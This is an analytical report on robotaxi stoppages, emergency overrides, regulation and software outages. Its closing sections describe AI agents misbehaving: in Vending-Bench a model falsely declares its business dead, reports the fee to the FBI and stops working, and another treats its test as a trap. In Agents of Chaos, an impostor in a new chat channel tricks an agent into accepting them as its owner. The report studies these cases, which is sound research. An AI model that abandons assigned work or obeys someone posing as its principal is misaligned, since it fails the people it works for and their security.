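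That seems the right fix for this failure, but it presumably makes the cars somewhat less safe. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution", and they presumably caught some mistakes. Knowing how many would show how much safety Waymo gave up to keep the cars moving. The fix also requires the cars to receive the message that there is a blackout, and Axios reported that the December outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights. A car that lost its connection before the message arrived would again wait for confirmation, as in December, but nobody would be able to send it.

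The fix is also narrow, because more decisive behaviour at dark junctions would not help a car with an empty battery. On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). By August the company was expanding to 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that its cars kept encountering situations they were not prepared to handle.

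### Wuhan: the whole fleet at once

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that Apollo Go cars were blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global (2026). GDN Online relayed a traffic officer's estimate of at least 100 cars. A Chinese retrospective, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), put the number at 80 to 100, on main routes including the city's second and third ring roads. The police reported no injuries, but the retrospective describes several rear-end collisions in which drivers could not avoid a stationary car.

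The failure inconvenienced some riders and frightened others. One rider, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, the rider pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds, was told there was a network fault, and got out and walked. On elevated roads the doors also opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into fast traffic, and Gioino (2026) reported that people remained trapped for up to two hours. In one case described by 凤凰网科技, a passenger got no useful help from the SOS button or the phone on the rear screen, and traffic police had to rescue them from a viaduct.

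The police attributed the incident to a suspected "system failure", which explains little. 凤凰网科技 reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were. That fits what the agent told the rider, and it would explain why so many cars stopped together. But The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) noted in July that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, and FintecDaily found no published details in September.

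If the account is right, every car did what its designers intended, and together they blocked the ring roads of a major city. Stopping in a live lane on a viaduct also falls far short of the expected minimal risk condition, since the motors and brakes presumably still worked. More assistants would have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but they would have made no difference here, because no number of assistants can help when the link itself is down. Someone then has to go to each car, or the car has to recover without help.

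### China's response

Baidu suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. In April the government stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles, which prevented operators from adding robotaxis to their fleets, starting pilot projects or expanding into more cities (Reuters, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Regulators also called for an industry-wide safety review, which ended in late June. The government then gradually resumed issuing permits, and one of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen.

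Apollo Go cars began reappearing in Wuhan in early July, some with safety drivers. By August people could book rides in several outlying districts, where the roads are simpler and a stopped car blocks fewer people. Customers in one of these districts, however, waited a long time without getting a car.

The most relevant change is in a draft mandatory national standard, completed on June 16. According to 凤凰网科技, if communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, the driving system must carry out a reasonable control strategy using its on-board systems, and may not leave the problem to remote staff. This directly addresses the weakness that the stoppage in Wuhan seems to have exposed. But a manufacturer could argue that stopping in the lane is "reasonable", in which case the cars in Wuhan may already have complied.

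A draft revision of the road traffic law, which had its first reading on August 25, would make the manufacturer or importer liable for traffic violations committed while the automated driving system was active. A company that blamed something else would have to prove it. A week earlier, Apollo Go had revised its terms, which list network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures as known risks that customers accept by ordering a ride. If the draft becomes law, the company may have to answer to the police for a car that blocks a viaduct, even though its passengers have accepted the risk of such failures.

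### Getting out by breaking something

The Waymo car on the San Diego trolley tracks had the opposite problem, since it could leave but had to break the crossing gate. The Machine Record places the crossing near the County Center/Little Italy station and states that a train was approaching. Murga confirms an incident at a San Diego trolley station, but the detail about the broken gate comes from the registry's entry.

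If it happened as described, breaking the gate was the right choice. A gate arm is cheap, and a car on the tracks endangers its occupants and everyone on the train. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on how vehicles should leave a minimal risk condition, discusses a similar dilemma for remote operators, who may have to choose between leaving a vehicle in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk. The paper treats a stop on the hard shoulder as only slightly above the accepted level of risk, so the operator has time to decide, but there is no time for that on a railway crossing.

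This is harder to turn into a rule. A strict ban on hitting barriers would have failed here, but software that drives through a barrier whenever it rates the car's position as dangerous will sometimes be wrong about the danger or about what the barrier protects. A barrier around an open trench, for example, looks much like any other. The rule would have to depend on which mistake is worse, and the car would have to determine that with the same sensors and software that had just left it on a railway line.

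### What a list of incidents can show

These cases could be flukes. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects a wider set of 11 entries from 2022 to 2026. Five come from a 2024 hearing in the California legislature, and the rest come from news reports and city filings. The paper labels each entry by the part of the driving software that fell short: perception (recognising what is there), planning (choosing what to do) or control (carrying it out). Seven entries have two labels.

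In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In 2026, a robotaxi stopped in a road in Austin near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until responders used the robotaxi's takeover control, as intended, to steer it away by hand.

A failure rate cannot be calculated from the list, because the paper counts neither failures nor the occasions on which one could have occurred, such as stops or miles driven. A car that pulls over safely and leaves two minutes later does not make the news. The entries are also not comparable, because one covers repeated stops in travel lanes by many cars, one concerns a food-delivery robot, and one is about a car that drove away from the police. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and not comprehensive, but say they aimed for a representative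 one. That is hard to accept when nearly half of it comes from a single hearing.

Another limit of the classification is that its labels all refer to the car, so none fits a queue of unanswered requests or a lost connection to the cloud. The North Beach stoppage appears under "control", with the good advice that disabled cars should pull over before they stop, but this does not explain why ten cars failed together.

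Even the San Francisco data are not enough to calculate a rate. Dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 crossings would be misleading, though it gives about 23 percent, because some of the stops happened elsewhere and a car that waited ten minutes at a dark signal and then drove on may be counted in both numbers.

### The crashes that did not happen

A fair account must also include the crashes that cautious cars prevent, although both figures here come from companies that sell rides in such cars. At the March hearing, Waymo's Michael Magee said that its cars have 88 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers do. Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026) reports a similar claim that Li, Baidu's chief executive, made in November, that the service's safety record is about ten times better than that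 of human drivers.

Taken at face value, Waymo's figure means that its cars have 12 serious crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have over the same distance. Avoiding those 88 crashes would outweigh delaying many buses, and probably some ambulances.

But the figure reflects everything that makes the cars safer, including the absence of drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones. Measuring how much of the benefit comes from stopping when in doubt would require comparing the same cars with and without that behavior. The crash figures also exclude the harm at issue here, such as a patient's 40-minute wait for an ambulance.

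Timing matters too, because the avoided crashes are spread over the year, while the stops cluster in the hours when a city is least able to handle them. On the day of the San Francisco outage, 911 operators took about 40 percent more calls than usual, and the fire department's calls rose by 58 percent. A good average safety record doesn't help much on such a day. Nobody has to accept mass stoppages to get that record, either, because a company can fix an overloaded help desk without making its cars drive more aggressively in ordinary traffic.

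### What California asked for

Supervisor Bilal Mahmood reminded the hearing that San Francisco has no power to regulate robotaxis. The state does, and a recent law, AB 1777, sets rules for how robotaxi companies deal with emergency services. Mahmood said it requires a response within 30 seconds, and contrasted that with the 50 minutes a dispatcher had spent on the phone. The law also lets responders tell driverless cars to keep out of an area, known as emergency geofencing.

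Geofencing should help with cars that can still move, but not with one already stuck inside the area. During the December fire, the city sent its first message to avoid the area at 5:32 p.m., and 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold about the car in the way. The 30-second rule addresses that delay more directly, but a prompt answer only helps if the person who answers can get the car moved.

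In its filing, the city asked the Commission to go further and make companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies about them, rehearse them, and disclose where and for how long their cars stop. Waymo told the Commission that the outage had raised no safety or reliability issue that the rulemaking needed to address, because the company had already identified improvements. The July 4 jam supports the city's case, because Waymo's changes dealt with dark traffic lights and its cars then got stuck for a different reason. Soon after the outage, Missy Cummings of George Mason University had argued for regulating how operators use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

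California took its strongest measure in November 2026. Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that the Department of Motor Vehicles had barred the company's cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents. Such a ban keeps the cars off the roads where people have the least time to react to a car stopped in the lane, but it doesn't make the cars any less likely to get stuck.

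## What is lost when people on the spot have no steering wheel or pedals?

Responders in Austin once cleared a stalled robotaxi from an emergency medical vehicle's path by steering it away. They could not have done this with a Tesla Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. Tesla deployed dozens of Cybercabs in Austin on September 3, 2026. The Texas Tribune put Tesla's driverless taxis of all models at just over 200, compared with more than 4,000 for Waymo, so nobody has much experience of freeing a stuck Cybercab. The best evidence is Tesla's instructions to emergency crews and passengers.

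### The controls that remain

| Control | Who can use it | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button, or "Pull Over" on the touchscreen or in the app | Passengers | Requests a stop at the side of the road | The driving system, plus the screen or phone if used |
| Unbuckling a seat belt | Passengers | Makes the car park | The driving system |
| Opening a cabin door | Passengers and responders | Makes the car stop and park | The driving system, and power for the outside button |
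| Hand signals and cones | Responders | Direct the car or hem it in | The cameras and the driving system |
| Remote immobilisation or movement | Tesla's staff, at a responder's request | Holds the car still or moves it | The remote link and power |
| On-screen joystick | Uniformed responders, after an identity check | Drives the car | The remote link, power and the touchscreen |
| Pushing | Uniformed responders, with help from Tesla's staff | Moves the car a very short distance | Low-voltage power and Neutral |
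| Cutting a power loop | Responders with tools | Cuts the motor off from the main battery | Access to the cable |
| Winching onto a truck | Tow crews | Takes the car away | A suitable truck |

Several of these are overrides only in a loose sense, because the driving software carries them out. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), pressing the Stop button requests that the car pull over, which may take longer on a highway. If the ride doesn't stop, or the passengers are in imminent danger, they can pull the door lever all the way up. This releases the latch mechanically, and the car should then stop in its lane, though at high speed it might pull over instead. The passengers' most forceful control therefore tends to leave the car in traffic, and the software still partly determines where it stops.

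Responders have a similar problem. If they can't reach Tesla's staff, Tesla wants them to "cage" the car before touching it, by placing obstacles on all sides where its cameras can see them. This works only if the software recognises the obstacles and keeps the car still, whereas wheel chocks and cable cutters don't depend on the software.

Crews isolate the motor by cutting a cable called the First Responder Loop in two places and removing the piece between, which opens switches inside the main battery. The primary loop is under the hood. If the car has low-voltage power, Tesla's remote staff open the hood, and if they can't, Tesla sends a team. If the car has no low-voltage power, crews can release the latch with an external 48-volt supply, but this doesn't work while the car still has power. So when a car has power but no connection to the remote staff, the people standing next to it can't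 use either method. They would have to reach a second loop behind the right-hand seat by cutting into the cabin trim or prying panels off the outside.

To shut the car down completely and make it safe to work on, crews cut a battery cable as well as the loop. This turns off the touchscreen and the speakers they may be using to talk to Tesla. The car also needs low-voltage power to roll, so they can no longer push it and may need a truck to move it.

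Hand signals are the most promising local control for the taxi at the dark junction. The Autopian quotes Tesla as saying that the Cybercab responds to clearly visible signals from first responders and can follow a path marked with cones, so an officer could perhaps wave the car across. It is unclear whether this still works once the car has lost its link, because its hazard lights then flash rapidly, which is also how it shows that autonomous mode is off.

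### What each failure takes away

There are four ways to move a Cybercab that will not move itself. Tesla's staff can move it remotely, which is mostly what Tesla wants, according to Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla's Cybercabs*. A responder can use the joystick, people can push the car, or a truck can carry it away.

The joystick inside the car still depends on the remote link, because Tesla's staff must check the responder's identification through a camera before they grant control. Pushing the car probably depends on the link too. In a short sheet for rescuers, Tesla instructs them to request control from its staff and make sure the car is in Neutral, and the longer guide describes no way for a responder to select Neutral without help from staff.

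Pushing the car is awkward even when everything works. The parking brake comes on if the car rolls faster than 5 mph or if the low-voltage power supply runs down. With no steering wheel, people may have to turn the front tyres by hand to steer.

The next table shows what still works after each failure. The last column is for a hypothetical Cybercab that has the steering wheel and pedals Tesla fits to some test cars and lets a responder use them without permission from remote staff. The steering in those cars is by wire and the pedals are electronic, so both are assumed to need low-voltage power.

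| What has failed | Remote staff | Joystick | Pushing | Truck | Wheel and pedals, if fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Touchscreen only | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remote link only | No | No | Only if already in Neutral | Yes | Yes |
| Low-voltage power | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Airbags have gone off | No | No | Only if the car can shift to Neutral | Yes | No |

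At the dark junction, the link fails first, so the officer can no longer reach the remote staff or use the joystick. The officer can still push the car, but only if it is already in Neutral. A touchscreen fault at this point would remove no further options, because the joystick is already unavailable. But if low-voltage power fails, the parking brake comes on and the touchscreen goes dark, because both run on that supply. The officer then has to wait for a truck, or for someone with a 48-volt supply to revive the battery. An ordinary 12-volt jump pack won't work, and Tesla advises against reconnecting the power at all after a collision.

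Several systems also fail at once when the airbags go off. The car disconnects its high-voltage system, so nobody can drive it by any means, and it may lose low-voltage power as well. But most modern cars are hard to move after a bad crash, and few people would expect to drive one away.

A wheel of this kind would therefore help only with a working car that has lost its link, not with one that has broken down or crashed. Leaving it out is still a serious gap, because one network fault can strand many working cars at once, as apparently happened in Wuhan. Trucks can free them one at a time, but a city that suddenly needs a hundred trucks will not get them quickly.

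### The fire department's complaint

Matthew McElearney, chief of the Austin Fire Department, has raised similar objections to the touchscreen controls. In an NBC interview that Wilkins quotes, he said they need power, limit the car's speed, and take some training or "finesse". He worried that somebody would try to roll the car slowly with their fingertips "and then it zigs when it's supposed to zag". He also had concerns about Waymo's and Zoox's vehicles.

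Tesla appears not to have answered him publicly, but it gave Austin's crews time with the car before the launch, according to Chemello. Leh (2026) reported at the end of September, in *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches*, that the crews had completed their training.

Training should help with the finesse. Neither training nor a by-wire wheel would help with a dead battery, so the federal steering-wheel requirement he wants would not fully answer his complaint. The speed limit is probably his weakest objection, because a crew has little reason to go fast when moving a car ten metres, though a car on a railway crossing might be an exception. A wheel would give his crews a control they already know how to use, in gloves and without making a phone call.

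### Why a designer would take the wheel out

One argument for removing the controls from driverless taxis is that passengers might misuse them. An ordinary car's driver has a licence and intends to drive, but a driverless taxi picks up strangers. Some are drunk, some have never learned to drive, and some will panic when the car does something odd but correct. No employee is there to stop them from grabbing the wheel. An empty taxi with working controls is also easier to steal.

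Matthew Skrzypczak, one of the two Cybercab riders who found the joystick on their screens, wrote in a post reproduced by Jalopnik that he suspected he wasn't supposed to see it, "but I try to manually drive the vehicle anyway!" He seems to have meant no harm; he tried the control because it was in front of him.

A well-meaning passenger may also take over badly. Researchers have studied this mostly with drivers in partly automated cars, who have to resume driving when the system requests it. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator, who either watched the road or read while the car drove itself. When the car prompted them to resume control in non-emergency conditions, they took from about 2 to 26 seconds. The median was roughly four and a half seconds for drivers who had been watching and six for those who had been reading.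 At 70 mph, a car covers nearly 190 metres in six seconds and about 800 in 26. Designers have to allow for the slowest passengers too, so the spread matters more here than the median.

Hurrying people does not solve this. In *Take Over!*, Gold and colleagues (2013) gave distracted drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning before an obstruction. Those with less time reacted sooner but generally drove worse, checking their mirrors less and braking more. They took control quickly enough but had not yet worked out what was around them.

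Robotaxi passengers would presumably do worse than these volunteers, who knew how to drive, sat in the driver's seat and expected a prompt. A passenger who grabs the wheel does so unprompted, perhaps because she has misread the situation. She may swerve into a lorry she hasn't seen to avoid a cyclist the car had already detected.

Removing the wheel also improves the cabin. In the test cars that have one, Tesla had to move the driver-side front airbag into the steering wheel and add structure to support the column, and nobody can secure a child seat on that side. (The point about child seats is theoretical for now, since Tesla doesn't allow children under 13 in Cybercabs.)

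These findings make a good case against giving passengers control of a moving car, but a much weaker one when the car is stuck. Someone who needs 26 seconds to get her bearings is dangerous on a highway, but at a junction where the car has already stood for ten minutes, she can take a minute to look around before she touches the controls. The studies measured how people take over at speed, whereas the person who needs to move a stuck taxi is usually a police officer or firefighter who has walked up to it.

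### Controls that only responders can use

A car can have a takeover control that is not open to passengers. Motional's manual-mode key lets the company keep a wheel in the car without letting every passenger drive. A designer who wants a cabin without a wheel or pedals could put a plug-in hand controller behind a locked panel, or keep Tesla's joystick and let a responder unlock it with a physical key.

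When a car loses its remote connection, a locked steering wheel helps only if people on the spot can unlock it offline. Tesla's Model Y robotaxis have ordinary steering wheels and pedals, but requiring remote approval to use them removes most of the benefit. Under Tesla's plan for those cars, responders first ask the staff to move the car remotely. If that fails, they request access to the controls, show identification to a camera and wait for a representative to grant it. A firefighter sitting at the wheel may therefore depend on someone in another city. Under the definitions in the first section, that wheel is barely a local control. Unless Tesla has some offline way to unlock the car, the wheel would add little to the table's last column when the link is down.

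Keys also create a security risk. If every fire engine in Texas carries one, some will go missing, and a single stolen master key could unlock a whole fleet. An electronic credential that expires, and that the car can check without a connection, would limit the damage, though fire departments would have to keep renewing it. The system would also have to keep passengers out of the access screen, which Tesla did not reliably do in September.

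None of these would free a car without power. A protected mechanical release for the parking brake would at least let people push it. But Tesla makes the brake come on when power fails so that a dead car won't roll down a hill, and a careless or malicious person could use the release to undo that protection. Requiring two people to work the release, or a wheel chock to physically unlock its lever, might be enough to prevent this. Either safeguard would be inexpensive, and carmakers have solved harder mechanical problems.

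The argument about drunk passengers therefore supports locking the controls much better than it supports removing them. A manufacturer can still fairly object, on separate grounds, that a second set of controls adds cost, weight and parts that can fail, and that responders will seldom need it.

### What US rules require

Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles under the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). No agency approves a new model in advance, though the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards. Several of the standards assume that a person will drive. Tesla's Cybercab has no pedals, but under FMVSS 135, brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control" (quoted in Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*).

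Tesla nevertheless certified the Cybercab as meeting every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit on the day of the launch, and its notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), lists an estimated 1,000 vehicles. Investigators will consider how far the certification relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to this kind of car. If Tesla can decide that for itself, a manufacturer could avoid a rule about a control by leaving the control out.

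On September 10, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath. They covered the foot brake, the mirrors, and turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car, since removing them afterwards could break the rule against disabling required safety equipment. Tesla asked for eight weeks beyond the original deadline of September 30 and got until October 30. It then answered, but Rivers found that the public version is one sentence declaring the entire file confidential. The audit still appears to be open, and NHTSA has published no finding.

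Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, tried self-certification before Tesla did. Condon (2026) recounts in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* that regulators investigated Zoox's cabs, which also have no steering wheel, and approved them only after a formal review. The approval, in August 2025, was an exemption for demonstration use, and Zoox had to remove or cover any statement that the vehicles complied with the standards. NHTSA therefore let the cars onto the road without accepting that they met the rules. At that time, the usual exemption for commercial vehicles covered at most 2,500 a year from each manufacturer. Certification has no such cap, so Tesla had an obvious reason to prefer it, because its chief executive, Elon Musk, has promised a national Cybercab service.

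In 2022, NHTSA also adapted its standards on protecting occupants in a crash to vehicles without driving controls, and in September 2025 it announced plans to revise several more standards.

The audit may not help McElearney much even if Tesla loses. A car with only a brake pedal could satisfy the wording of FMVSS 135, but the pedal would not help his crews move a stopped car. Austin can't solve this either. Texas has companies attest that their vehicles meet the state's requirements, and the city's role is mostly coordination and emergency preparedness, according to Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat* (2026). The federal standards cover the car's equipment, and none of the reported audit questions concerns who can move the car when its link is down.

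### Germany's technical supervisor

German law relies on a human supervisor for what the American standards handle with equipment. Germany amended its road traffic act, the Straßenverkehrsgesetz, in 2021 to allow self-driving vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle must have a "technical supervisor", defined in section 1d as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and approve manoeuvres for it. The supervisor need not be in the vehicle and may work from a control centre.

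Under Section 1e, a vehicle that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, propose possible manoeuvres to the supervisor and send the data needed to judge them. For example, a car behind a broken-down lorry might propose crossing a solid line. If the supervisor approves a manoeuvre, the car carries it out. For other difficulties that the car cannot handle alone, the supervisor need only be able to specify a manoeuvre. The car must check that manoeuvre and refuse it if it would endanger people.

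This is remote assistance with a legal duty attached. The supervisor must be able to stop the car at any time but cannot take direct control, because the car does all the driving and can reject instructions on safety grounds. This protects people when a supervisor misjudges the scene through a camera, but a car with a faulty sensor may also reject a safe way out, as Smith suspected might have happened in San Francisco.

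The German act is stricter than J3016 about stopping. It defines the minimal risk condition as a standstill in the safest place possible, with the hazard lights on, taking account of other road users and third parties as well as the occupants. This comes close to the minimum that Smith wanted. Section 1f then requires the supervisor to contact the occupants immediately and start whatever measures are necessary to protect traffic.

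The act also covers the failure that matters most for the Cybercab, the loss of the radio link between a vehicle and its supervisor. The link must be sufficiently stable and secure, and if it breaks, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. A German taxi that lost its link at a dark junction should therefore stop somewhere better than the stop line, if it can get there. But the supervisor cannot approve a manoeuvre while the link is down, and these provisions do not require a wheel, a key or any other control that would let a police officer beside the car take over.

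## Have software systems and AI agents locked out the people who could repair them?

Software has several times locked out the people who could repair it, and the best-documented cases involve ordinary automation rather than AI. Facebook in 2021 and Amazon in 2025 published detailed reports on outages in which their networks reached states that the automation could not recover from. In both outages, engineers also lost some of the tools they would normally have used to fix them.

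### Facebook, October 2021

Facebook (now Meta), Instagram and WhatsApp went offline on October 4, 2021. Facebook (2021) traced the outage to routine maintenance on its backbone, the private network that connects its data centres. A command intended to assess the backbone's capacity took down every connection in it. An audit program should have blocked the command but failed to because of a bug.

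An automatic safeguard then made things worse. Facebook's smaller facilities run its DNS servers, which translate its web names into numerical addresses. These servers advertise their location to the rest of the internet. Facebook had set them to withdraw the advertisement if they could not reach its data centres, because that normally indicates a bad connection. This works when one facility has a fault and others can take over. On October 4 every facility lost its connection to the data centres, so all the servers withdrew their advertisements, much as the Apollo Go cars in Wuhan apparently all stopped together. The DNS servers still worked, but the rest of the internet could not find them.

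The backbone failure cut the engineers' usual route into the data centres, and their out-of-band network, a separate connection kept for emergencies, was down too. The loss of DNS then broke many of the internal programs they used to investigate outages.

Engineers could still enter the data centres, so Facebook sent them there to work on the equipment in person. They had to get through heavy physical security and then work on hardware that Facebook had made difficult to modify even with physical access. Data Center Frontier's *Facebook* put the outage at more than five hours, and the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes put it at more than seven.

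In the first section's terms, the state was outside A but inside B, because people on site had a local control. The control's weakness was T, the time they needed to use it. Facebook's report defends the delay as a reasonable tradeoff for better security on ordinary days. That seems right for a social network, where a few extra hours offline are expensive but rarely dangerous, though it would be harder to defend for a system that dispatches ambulances.

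### Amazon, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, had an outage on October 19 and 20, 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how automation emptied the address record for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on.

One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan that lists which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans independently of each other. The failure needed an unlucky sequence:

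1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and started to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The first Enactor, still relying on its original check, overwrote the new plan with its old one at DynamoDB's main address in the region.
4. The second Enactor ran a routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use.

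The address then pointed to no machines. The loss of the active plan also left the records inconsistent, which stopped every Enactor from applying further plans. AWS had built the Enactor to allow recovery "in any scenario" and ran three copies in separate locations. Separate copies protect against the loss of one, but all three depended on the same inconsistent records.

Engineers could still intervene by hand. They identified the problem after 50 minutes, but some of their own tools depended on DynamoDB, and they had to get those working before they could make the main repair. By the time they had restored the address, other systems had become stuck.

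| What got stuck | What people did | Time it took |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB's address record, which no Enactor could update | Corrected it by hand | 11:48 p.m. to 2:25 a.m. |
| The manager of physical servers, which could not finish its backlog | Limited incoming work and restarted selected machines | 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. |
| Network settings for new virtual machines, delayed by another backlog | Reduced the load | 5:28 to 10:36 a.m. |
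| Load balancers, which kept removing healthy machines from service | Switched off the automatic removal | 5:30 to 9:36 a.m. |

The whole event lasted about fourteen and a half hours, and operators were still restoring some databases the next morning. In the last row, a stop control worked well because the automation was making things worse and the engineers only had to switch it off.

AWS's customers also lost access. Many administrators couldn't sign in to manage their systems until 1:25 a.m., and customers couldn't open or view support cases until 2:40. The support site moved to another region during the outage, as designed. It was also designed to bypass the account-checking system if that system failed to respond. Instead, the system responded with invalid data, so the bypass didn't take effect and the site turned away legitimate users.

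### When the cause has gone and the system stays stuck

The server manager was still stuck after engineers had fixed DynamoDB. It keeps a lease on each physical server, which it has to renew every few minutes, and many leases had expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS, which calls this "congestive collapse", had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers tried several other measures before they began to limit incoming work and restart machines at 4:14 a.m.

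Engineers call this pattern a metastable failure. A system stays overloaded after the original cause has gone because the overload generates more work. In an invented example, a server can handle 100 requests a second and receives 80. If a user's program gets no answer within five seconds, it sends the request again, and it gives up after three attempts. The server can't detect which programs have stopped waiting, so it works through every request in order.

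If the server freezes for three seconds, 240 requests pile up. All of them still get an answer within five seconds, so nobody sends a repeat. The server has 20 requests a second of spare capacity and clears the queue in twelve seconds.

If the server freezes for ten seconds, the programs start to repeat their requests halfway through, and 1,200 requests are waiting when it resumes. The server reaches each one too late for the answer to be useful. Every user now sends three requests instead of one, which raises the load from 80 requests a second to 240, while the server can handle only 100. The queue grows by 140 requests a second, even though the freeze is over and there are no more users than before.

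To fix this, the operators have to empty the queue and also turn some requests away until the repeats die down. If they only emptied the queue, the programs that were waiting would resend their requests over the next five seconds, still at 240 a second, and the queue would pass 500 in under four seconds. At that length the wait exceeds five seconds, so the cycle would restart. This is roughly why AWS limited incoming work as well as restarting machines.

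The robotaxi queue in the third section shrank once demand fell below what the remote assistants could handle. A metastable queue keeps growing even at normal demand, because waiting creates more requests. The robotaxi queue could become metastable if cars sent a new request each time one went unanswered.

Repeated requests can also burden other people's systems. While Facebook was down, billions of devices kept asking for its address, and stray DNS traffic rose 40 percent worldwide, according to the head of Packet Clearing House, which supports internet infrastructure, quoted in Krebs on Security (2021). Facebook's engineers worried that the returning traffic would crash the system again, since power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts and was about to jump back. They restored services gradually, as they had practised in drills that took whole regions offline,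 although they had never rehearsed losing the backbone.

### AI agents that stop trying

An AI agent can get stuck by misreading its situation, even when everything around it works. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine to run, with $500 to start and a fee of $2 a day. Each model ordered stock by e-mail and directed a second program that stood in for a person filling the machine. Each had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

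Most failures started with the same small mistake. A supplier confirmed a delivery date, and the model ordered a restock on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived, so the restock failed. A person would have checked again in the afternoon, but the models often went off on a tangent from which they "rarely recover".

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average, $2,217.93, compared with $844.05 for the one person who tried the task. But in its shortest run it treated undelivered orders as delivered, declared the business closed, and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. It kept receiving an automatic message to continue its mission. It answered that the business was dead, and it sold nothing more before the run ended almost 700 messages later. In another run, OpenAI's o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages typing the names of its tools as ordinary text, which did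 not operate them.

Recovery was possible, as one run with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash showed. The model declared its business a failure early on, but more than 800 messages later it responded to the date of a delivery e-mail, restocked the machine and made some sales. A full memory does not explain the breakdowns, because Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its memory had filled, and GPT-4o mini did worse when it had more memory.

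These are stuck states in the sense defined earlier, because the money and the goods were available but the software did not select the actions that used them. They were hardly unrecoverable, though, since telling the model that its delivery had come might well have been enough. The simulation had no person to do this, and the automatic reminder did not mention the delivery. The experiment therefore shows how easily an agent can leave A, but the software did not lock anyone out.

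The models in that paper are now old. The successor test runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,514.70 on the leaderboard in *Vending-Bench 2*, published by Andon Labs, which runs the test. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, far more than any of these models earned.

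An average balance does not directly measure how often a model gets stuck, but the spread across runs is some evidence. The leaderboard lists GPT-6 Astra's spread as plus or minus $1,074. If even one of its runs had ended near the initial $500, the spread would have to be about three times as large, so none of its runs seems to have collapsed early, as Sonnet's did.

Newer models can still misread their situation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth in a test of running a vending machine for a year. The model correctly worked out that it was being tested, and it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. It kept trading, but an agent that assumes its surroundings are fake may handle a real emergency badly.

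### The agent that accepted a new owner

*Vending-Bench* involved no people whom an agent could lock out, but in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) the agents had real owners. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with e-mail, an account on the chat service Discord, and permission to edit its own operating instructions. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents.

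One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another person changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and asked Ash for privileged actions. Ash refused in the channel where the two had already been talking, because it could identify the impostor by their Discord user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes. The impostor then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier suspicion and accepted the name without checking the ID.

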